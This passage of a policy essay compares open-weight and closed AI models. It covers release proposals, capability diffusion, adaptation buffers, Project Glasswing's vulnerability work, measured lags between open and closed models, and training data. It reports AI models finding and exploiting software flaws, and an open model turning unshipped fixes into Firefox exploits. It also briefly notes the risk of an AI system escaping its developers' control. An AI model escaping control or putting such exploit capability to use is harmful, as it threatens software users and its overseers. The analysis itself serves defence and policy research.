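Jake Gold, a software engineer, goes much further than the July signatories. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes a law under which any AI model that a company offers to the public "has to be released as open weights". Internal and research models would be exempt. Gold published the proposal on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for slower frontier development and asked governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company.

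Gold expects such regulation to end in regulatory capture. The leading companies would help write the rules, because few others understand the technical details. Every incident would also lead to more rules. A duty to publish would be simpler, and Gold believes it would leave companies nothing to "game or dodge".

Gold doesn't explain why publication would slow development, but the argument appears to rest on profit. A company that leads with a closed model can charge a high price until others catch up. If it had to publish the weights on the first day, other hosts could sell the same model at close to its running cost, so the company would have less reason to spend billions on the next one. In a related argument for closed models, Brookings, a Washington think tank, says that control over how customers use a model gives its developer a strong incentive to invest in it.

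There is some evidence that open models earn less. Mozilla's July edition found that they accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. A translated transcript published by The Low Down (2026) quotes Liang as saying that model companies cannot earn windfall profits because they differ only in time and cost, though he has not confirmed the transcript.

DeepSeek has nevertheless kept developing new models. It sells access through its API, and ChinaTalk cites the company's own calculation from February 2025 that its R1 model brought in 562,027 dollars a day on average, a profit of 545% over the cost of running the model, excluding development costs. DeepSeek also raised 50 billion yuan (about 7 billion dollars) in 2026, 40% of it from Liang himself. A publication duty would slow companies that depend on sales much more than it would slow those with a rich founder, a state sponsor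 or another business to pay for training.

A law requiring companies to publish their models would also help the leader's competitors, who could start from its newest model the day it came out, without the expense of distilling it. The leader might slow down while several others sped up, and the overall race would slow only if those others could not afford to go much further. If the law applied only in the United States, a foreign company could build on the published American models and keep its own improvements private.

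The exemption for internal models is a larger problem. Suppose a model costs 3 billion dollars to train and would earn 6 billion if it stayed closed, but only 1 billion if its developer had to publish it. If sales were the model's only value, the law would make the project unprofitable. But if the model is worth another 4 billion to its developer as a tool for building the next one, the project is still profitable. The developer might then keep the model private, because publishing it would give rivals the same tool. In the transcript, Liang says the first goal of DeepSeek's models is to be useful to DeepSeek itself, so that it can develop the next version faster.

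A company could also sell finished work, such as software or legal research, without offering customers the model that produced it. Lawmakers would have to decide when this counts as offering a model to the public, and the leading companies would want to help write that definition too.

Gold's proposed law would also stop companies from offering a risky but useful model only through a hosted service with filters and monitoring, a compromise that matters for safety. They would have to either publish the model permanently or keep it from the public.

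## The case for preparing for capabilities that will spread

A third group of researchers thinks that both sides overemphasise the decision whether to release a model. A capability that only one company has today will probably be cheap and widely available within a few years, even if that company never publishes its model's weights. Withholding a model therefore only delays the spread of its capabilities, and the value of that delay depends largely on whether people use it to build defences.

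### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities spread even when developers keep their weights private. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips delivered more computation per dollar and researchers found training methods that needed less computation.

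Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends in one equation. If a developer spends *i* dollars, the price of chips determines how many calculations it can buy, *f*ₕ(*i*). The quality of its training methods, *f*ₐ, determines the performance *p* that it gets from them:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, so a developer can reach the same *p* with a smaller *i*, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, or a higher *p* with the same *i*, which they call the performance effect.

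Suppose a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each have a fixed training budget, and that a model must reach a certain performance before it can find serious software flaws. The large company reaches that level first, the firm later and the individual last. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company's newest model is well past that level, so the company may be able to use its newest model to defend against the older capability.

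The cost of catching up can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computation AI chips deliver per dollar doubles roughly every two years. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation (Kembery, 2024), cites an estimate that the computation a language model needs to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months. If both trends continued, matching a model that cost 100 million dollars to train would cost about 1.8 million three years later. The margin of error on the second estimate is 5.3 to 13 months, so the cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 5 million.

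The leaders' advantage grows when they increase their spending faster than everyone else, as they have done for years. It shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling, because the followers keep improving after the leaders no longer can.

Publishing weights bypasses the access effect, because people who download a model don't have to train it. Pilz and colleagues therefore warn developers against publishing their most advanced models. They want to preserve the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless people.

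### Five ways around the gatekeepers

Many proposals for controlling AI, including the treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on the large data centres that powerful models have needed so far. Kembery names five developments that could undermine such controls:

- **Small models** need too little computation to reach regulatory thresholds, and many more people can afford to train and run them.
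- **Hidden models** escape regulators' notice during training.
- **Augmented models** gain capabilities after their original training.
- **Decentralised processes** use scattered computers instead of one large, visible data centre.
- **Open-weight models** are available to anyone who downloads them.

These developments can reinforce one another. For example, someone could download a model and augment it using too little computation to fall under the treaty's limits. Kembery also suggests that the best AI models may help researchers find more efficient methods, which would make small models more capable.

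Kembery extrapolates that training a model as good as the best of 2024 could cost about as much as a family car by 2029, but warns that progress might stall first. So far, the release of open weights has probably done more to spread capabilities than the shrinking of models, since people can already download models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning whichever models are most capable at the time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier stays expensive, so governments can watch the few companies that reach it, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so a government that wanted to contain it indefinitely would have to watch more and more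 people.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls are easier to enforce because the weapons depend on a scarce physical material. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that these controls have involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

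Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and it ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for a time. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, which gives defenders more time to prepare without delaying any release.

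Delaying the spread of a capability can prevent much more harm if defenders use the time to prepare. As an invented example, suppose a capability would cause 10 units of harm a month once it spread, or 600 units over the next five years. A six-month delay avoids 60 units. If defenders use those months to build protections that halve the harm afterwards, they avoid another 270.

### Who has to do what

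*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the work that a buffer makes possible. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability, taking its spread as given. People can make an attack harder or riskier to attempt (avoidance), make an attempt less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage from a successful one (remedy). In the table below, the measures against an attack on a power grid come from the paper, and the last two columns are illustrative.

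| Type | Measure | Who would act | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to trace and prosecute attackers across borders | Governments | Countries hand over evidence and suspects when asked |
| Defence | AI tools that find and repair flaws in software | Software makers and grid operators | An outside team using a frontier model fails to break in |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid | Hospitals and grid operators | Operators restore power within a set time in an exercise |

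Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of three steps: forecast and assess the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure their effect. Governments would fund independent research on AI risks, set up systems for reporting incidents and help pay for the preparations. AI developers would test models before deployment, share the results and release models in stages, so that others have time to prepare.

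A government can easily neglect to measure the effect of its preparations. It can count the engineers it has trained or the money it has spent, but it can't tell from either number whether the grid would survive an attack.

### Project Glasswing

Software security provided a large real-world test in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic said that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave selected defenders early access instead of selling the model to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

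The programme was an explicit attempt to use the time before similar capabilities spread. Anthropic expected them to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In June it added about 150 organisations to the programme, including some in power, water and health care.

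The large software companies seem to have used the time well. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded, with thirteen organisations that had early access. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the programme, attackers exploited 1.4% of their flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points.

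However, the share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws in total, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. The extra disclosures apparently did not help attackers, but attacks did not become rarer either. Mosk's data also cover only published flaws. Companies usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so the data would not include flaws they had found but not yet fixed.

Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, has such a backlog. In its first progress update, in May, Anthropic said it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,276 distinct flaws, excluding withdrawn ones, and marked only 217 as fixed, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

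The true number of fixes may be higher. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202. But even 421 is small, and many reports waste the volunteers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

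Anthropic gives much larger totals for discovery. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project. But the number of flaws defenders fixed is a much better measure of whether they used the buffer than the number they found.

A fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack took at most two days and cost about 1,000 dollars in computation, after more than 100,000 dollars of preparatory research. The same approach failed against Chrome. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, only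 four months after Glasswing began, so the buffer was short for this kind of attack. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then delivering them faster.

Early access also helps only the defenders the developer selects. Glasswing left out Chinese and Russian companies, as well as the independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the participating companies' software moved much of their effort to other companies' products, which probably helped the excluded firms somewhat indirectly. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to more security professionals through three levels of vetted access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

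### Why biology takes longer

Software defenders can search their own systems with the same model an attacker would use, write a fix and send it to millions of computers. Doctors lack this advantage because, even if a better AI model designed a vaccine more quickly, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients.

| | Software flaw | New pandemic virus |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a response | About two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos, according to Anthropic | About eleven months from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome to the first Western vaccine approval |
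| Reaching the public | Days or weeks for software that updates itself, but often much longer for older industrial systems | Months or years to manufacture and distribute enough doses |
| Preparing beforehand | Find and fix flaws before attackers do | Screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, monitor for outbreaks and develop broadly effective vaccines |
| Main bottleneck | People to check reports and write and install fixes | Clinical trials, factories and public health systems |

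Developing COVID-19 vaccines in eleven months was exceptionally fast, and it followed years of research on related viruses and vaccine methods. Researchers have tried for decades to develop a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's suggestions, without success. Some of the other measures could be ready much sooner. Governments can buy masks in advance, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus.

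DNA screening is especially useful because, as Pilz and colleagues note, it could stop an attacker even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. A person who gets instructions from a model still needs materials and equipment, and suppliers can refuse to sell them.

### When the buffer is too short

Critics can object that some defences will not be ready in time. If an open model matched a dangerous closed one after six months, and the necessary defences took four years to build, defenders would need to start three and a half years before the closed model existed. Delaying the open release by another year would help, but defenders who started when the closed model appeared would still finish two and a half years late.

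Toner largely accepts this. If AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive within a few years, she does not "particularly like our chances". She still prefers preparation to indefinite containment because she expects containment to fail as costs fall, and to require very intrusive surveillance in the meantime. She adds that defenders can start preparing before a dangerous model exists. In 2025 she argued that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, since OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create them.

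This answer works for measures that are useful whatever AI can do, such as stockpiles and disease monitoring, which would also help against a natural pandemic. It works less well for threats that nobody has foreseen or that overwhelm even good defences. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a more capable model would always protect people from biological threats, because even a very capable one might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They accept that governments may have to restrict the development and spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers.

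In those cases, the third view resembles the argument for withholding dangerous models, but it gives withholding a more limited purpose. A government that delayed a release to prepare for engineered viruses could say which defences it was waiting for, and lift the restriction once they were working. The government would also need developers in other countries to wait.

Defences against human attackers may also do little against an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Toner excludes that danger from her argument because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools used by other people, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that if the most advanced models are hard to control, defenders may not be able to rely on them.

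## How far open models trail closed ones

How long defenders have to prepare depends largely on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. This lag also limits what a company gains by withholding a dangerous model, and it determines how many months of progress users give up when they choose a model nobody can take away. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months, mainly because researchers measure different things, but many are close to four or five.

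### How to measure a lag

The basic method is to take an open model's score on a test, find the date when a closed model first scored at least as well, and count the days since then. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the lag at release as a formula:

gap = *D* − *T*

Here *D* is the day the open model came out, and *T* is the first day any closed model reached the open model's score.

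*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December.

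An open model's lag grows by a day every day, so the lag of open models as a group shrinks only when a better one comes out. If that happens every 90 days and each new leader is 60 days behind at release, the group's lag grows from 60 days to 150 before the next release and averages 105. A figure from release day therefore makes open models look much better than an average over the whole period does, even if both are correct.

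A lag in days also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is now. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 was the best closed model, with a score of 368, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. Nobody can yet say how long open models will take to reach 368. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls this the forward-looking question. Researchers can answer only the backward-looking question of how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. The two answers will differ if progress speeds up or slows down.

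### Estimates from 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that open models trail closed ones by four months on average. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May by taking the best open model available and finding the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

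Epoch's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones depends on how it defines catching up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

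Open models are further behind on some specific skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking in October, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its own hacking tests in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out an entire attack. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude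 Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

The LessWrong analysis used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to pass each score that closed models had already passed. It found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with mostly private questions.

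| Source | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Days since a closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December; Ergo: 175 at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Daily average on a general index, with near-ties counted as catching up | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of the tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
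| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Time taken to pass each score threshold on 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months (public tests), 8 to 10 months (private tests) |

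### What four months means for the work a model can do

Mozilla's estimate, the easiest to translate into practical terms, uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. Mozilla calculated that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months.

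With time horizons doubling every 5.5 months, open models that are 4.4 months behind are 0.8 of a doubling behind (4.4 ÷ 5.5), so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have one of about 7 hours.

Mozilla concludes that open and closed models can both do tasks that take less than eight hours, and that neither can do tasks that take more than twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. The open model would complete some 12-hour tasks, and a user who needed a 90% success rate would have to give either model much shorter tasks.

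The same lag would matter more if progress were faster. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every three months, closed models that were 4.4 months ahead could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as open models could.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes only from how the lag is measured. Suppose closed models first scored 50% on a test in January, 60% in April and 70% in July, and an open model raised the open record from 45% to 70% in October. Raschka's method gives a lag of three months, because a closed model first scored 70% in July. The method in the LessWrong analysis gives a separate lag for each score, nine months for 50%, six for 60% and three for 70%, or six on average.

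The counting method can't explain the difference between public and private tests, though, because the LessWrong analysis used the same one for both. A more likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them to well-known tests, either deliberately or by training on data that contains the questions. Epoch AI also says open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its own estimate may be too low.

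But the private tests may exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which may have raised its closed models' scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass a threshold first by luck. The true lag on unfamiliar problems is probably longer than four months but may well be shorter than eight.

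Evidence from real work is scarce. *Archi* (2026) describes an AI system that answers questions for staff at CMS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. The system's best version using Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, matched one using GPT-5.3, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. That agrees with the general estimates, but it covers only answering questions from retrieved documents.

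Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most can answer nearly all the questions, which makes open models seem to have caught up. For this reason, the research firm SemiAnalysis objects to drawing one long trend line. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and compares the models of each era on the tests that people cared about at the time. A test can also be too hard to rank models reliably. Yaroslavvb warns that the models of 2023 score so low on an index built from today's difficult benchmarks that their order is unreliable.

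Every estimate leaves out models that companies have not released. If a company finishes a model three months before launching it, and an open model matches it four months after the launch, the public lag is four months but the company has been ahead for seven. Outsiders can't measure the delay before launch, which varies between companies. The omission matters most to someone worried about a secret lead, as Amodei is about China, and less to a defender who wants to know when a publicly known capability will become freely available.

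A general index can hide large differences between skills. In Mozilla's September comparison, Kimi K3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (88.3 against 88.8) and took first place in a contest where developers vote on website code. But Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work such as reports and analyses. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

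The difference is larger for long documents. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. Both models accept inputs of that length, so a buyer who compared only their specifications would miss the difference.

Open models are also further behind in hacking, as K3.1 Pro shows. On Raschka's general index, it was 64 days behind when its weights came out. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, it performed about as well on AISI's newest simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. That puts it four to five months behind in hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which may account for some of the difference, but earlier open models without such cuts were also further behind on long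 attacks than on general tests.

The right estimate also depends on what someone can afford to run. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, a longer wait than for the largest open models. For people who rent, lower prices favor open models. AISI compared models on equal numbers of tokens, but at advertised prices a full attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same budget would buy about 70 attempts with the open model for each one with the closed model, which would help if the open model succeeded occasionally.

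### Whether the gap is narrowing

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a line through open models' lags behind closed ones since mid-2024 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular index. The line reached zero on 3 December 2026.

Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 measures from the same company had stayed at just under five months throughout. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two on coding, but they had fallen slightly further behind on most of the other measures. Another post, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, repeated the exercise with Epoch's index and got a noticeably different curve. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

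| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Dborin) | 15 months | 1 to 2 months in June 2026 | Much narrower |
| Hacking (AISI) | 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months in July 2026 | Narrower |
| Average of 18 measures (Dborin) | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months in June 2026 | Flat |
| General index (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months on average, January to May 2026 | Slightly wider |
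| Private tests (*How far behind are open models*) | Shortest around January 2025 | 8 to 10 months in 2026 | Wider |

The case for a narrowing gap rests mainly on coding, hacking and two broader claims. Cloutier and colleagues compared three eras and found that in each, open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model. That is only two halvings, and it doesn't mean that open models are closer to the best closed ones, which keep improving in the meantime. If the first closed model of an era comes out in January, a much better one in March, and an open model that matches the first in July, the open model has caught up in six months, but users of closed models have had something better for four months.

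The other claim comes from Mozilla, which calculated that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would close the gap of 0.8 of a doubling in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's, and small changes in either rate would change that date considerably. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's estimate that open models lag by 4.4 months is still credible because it is close to Epoch's independent estimate, but no independent estimate supports the forecast of parity.

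A single closed release can also widen the gap again. When it was released in April, Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. AISI warned in July that the shorter lag it reported did not show whether open models could repeat that jump.

Open models did not follow the jump at first. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in a British and American assessment that month, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on AISI's simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. By December, open models had followed the jump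 with roughly the usual delay, and AISI concluded after testing K3.1 Pro that the gap in months had "broadly held".

Overall, the evidence suggests a lag that moves up and down around four or five months without closing. Coding is the clearest exception.

### What the lag gives each of the three views

A lag of four to seven months makes it hard for supporters of testing and limits to justify restraint by one company, as the earlier example of testing showed. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took the argument further in June, when Western governments were debating who should have access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model. But the lag also helps regulators. Dangerous capabilities usually appear in closed models first, so tests of those models can show what to look for in open ones several months later. Regulators could use that time to set the thresholds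 for a testing rule that applies to all developers.

Supporters of free release can argue that organisations lose little by choosing independence. A tax office that switches to the best open model gives up a few months of progress, and might not notice in routine work. An organisation that works with very long documents would give up much more. The lag also weakens the claim that open models put defenders on equal terms with attackers, because hacking is one of the skills where open models are furthest behind. A bank that relies on them will search its software for flaws with tools several months behind those of a bank that can use the best closed models.

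The lag partly determines how much time people have to prepare, and they should plan for the short end of the range. An average of four months includes the weeks just before an open release, when the lag is longest, but the time to prepare ends on the day of the release. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview, for instance, had just under seven months before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which performs comparably to Mythos 5.

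## Which inputs are free and which are scarce

Open models will stay only a few months behind closed ones as long as their developers can keep training better models. Developers need data, software, knowledge of training methods and many chips, and some also train their models on the answers of stronger closed models. Anyone can download the data, the software and the research papers, but a few companies control the chips and the stronger models and can refuse to supply them.

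### Web text

Much of the public text used for training comes from Common Crawl, an American non-profit whose software has followed links around the web since 2008 and saved the pages it found. A typical monthly crawl collects two to three billion pages, or several hundred terabytes before compression. The archive has more than 250 billion pages, and anyone may copy it.

Raw web pages make poor training material because they contain menus, advertisements, spam and endless repetition. In 2024 Hugging Face published FineWeb, a collection of English text made from 96 of these crawls, and documented how its engineers had cleaned it:

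1. They dropped pages that appeared on lists of pornographic and malicious websites.
2. They extracted the main text of each page and discarded the menus and code around it.
3. They kept pages that a language-recognition program scored at 0.65 or higher for English.
4. They removed pages with signs of poor quality, such as many repeated lines, which left about 36 trillion tokens.
5. They removed near-copies within each crawl, which left about 20 trillion.
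6. They applied further quality rules, masked email addresses, and published the remaining 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 44 terabytes.

Finding near-copies is the hardest of these computations, because nobody can compare every pair among billions of pages. The engineers split each page into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 short fingerprints from them. For any two pages, the chance that a given fingerprint matches equals *s*, the proportion of their distinct five-word runs that both pages contain. The engineers then sorted the fingerprints into 14 groups of 8, and treated two pages as copies if all 8 fingerprints in any group matched. The chance of that is

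1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The method has about a 5% chance of matching two pages that share half their runs, 77% if they share three quarters, and 99% if they share 85%. It therefore removes most near-copies and keeps pages that only cover the same subject.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. When the engineers removed them across all 96 crawls together, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on that text did hardly better than one trained on text with the duplicates left in. They learned this by training more than 70 test models, which took about 80,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Others can now use the cleaned text and the lessons from those tests without repeating the work.

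The research institute AI2 published a broader collection, Dolma 3, in November 2025. It has about 9.3 trillion tokens and includes scientific papers, computer code and mathematics as well as web pages. AI2 selected about 6 trillion of those tokens to train its OLMo 3 models, and published that selection too.

The Swiss national model that Mozilla praises, Apertus, is similarly open. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. They left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even where older crawls contained copies. An outsider can check all this, but repeating the training would be much harder. It took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the rule of thumb used earlier for fine-tuning, and ran on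 up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer.

Website owners can withhold text from future crawls. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, found in 2024 that more than a quarter of the most important sources in C4, an older but widely used collection of web text, had completely barred AI crawlers. Existing copies still contain what those sites published earlier, so the free supply isn't shrinking, but it is becoming less current. Companies also hold text that was never public, such as customers' conversations with a model, and nobody else can train on it unless the companies share it.

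### Biological sequences

Scientists made biological data open deliberately. In 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to publish new stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours, partly to stop anyone from using patents to restrict access to the genome. Journals and funding agencies later required researchers to deposit their sequences in public databases. The American database, GenBank, held about 34 trillion letters of genetic code in 2025 and exchanges new entries daily with its European and Japanese counterparts. In an epidemic, this openness lets vaccine developers start work as soon as someone publishes the genome of a new virus.

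AI models trained on biological data can predict how a change to a gene or protein will affect its function. That helps people design medicines, but a sufficiently good model might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Recent proposals would therefore restrict a small part of the data and leave the rest open.

In an early voluntary step, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, the genome model it released in February 2025. This changed one model, but anyone could still get the omitted sequences from public databases.

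A February 2026 proposal in *Science*, endorsed by more than 100 researchers, would sort biological data into five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open to everyone. Researchers would need approval to use the most sensitive data, such as measurements of how particular changes make a virus with pandemic potential spread more easily.

One objection is that no rule can retrieve the copies that already exist. Laboratories around the world have downloaded the public databases, which have held the genomes of many dangerous viruses for decades.

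But a model can't learn from a genome alone which changes would make a virus more dangerous. That information comes mostly from laboratory experiments, which are slow and expensive, and many of them haven't been done yet. If the amount of such data doubled every two years and governments restricted only new results, three quarters of all the data would be restricted after four years. Restrictions could therefore still work for experimental results, even if they come too late for viral genomes.

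Restricting access to experimental data would also create problems. Someone would have to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a vaccine laboratory in a poor country might wait months for approval. GISAID, a database of influenza and COVID-19 virus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and agree not to republish the data. Many laboratories share sequences there that they would not put in a fully open database, but some scientists have complained that GISAID cut off their access without good reason. Restricted data could also leak, so the rule would have to limit how many people could download the data as well as require identity checks.

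### Software and published methods

Software is the least scarce input. PyTorch, a free program that began at Meta, handles the basic mathematics of training. Megatron, from Nvidia, divides a large training run among thousands of chips, and vLLM runs the finished model. The licences for all three programs let anyone use and change them, so their makers have no practical way to withhold them from a particular country or company.

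Methods spread through research papers, often within months:

| Method | What it does | Published | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses what a model stores about earlier text, which saves memory | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 |
| Muon | Adjusts a model's weights more efficiently during training | Keller Jordan, an American researcher, late 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 |
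| R1's training method | Rewards a model for reaching correct answers, so that it learns to reason at length | DeepSeek, January 2025 | A small Berkeley team reproduced the effect on number puzzles within days, for about 30 dollars |
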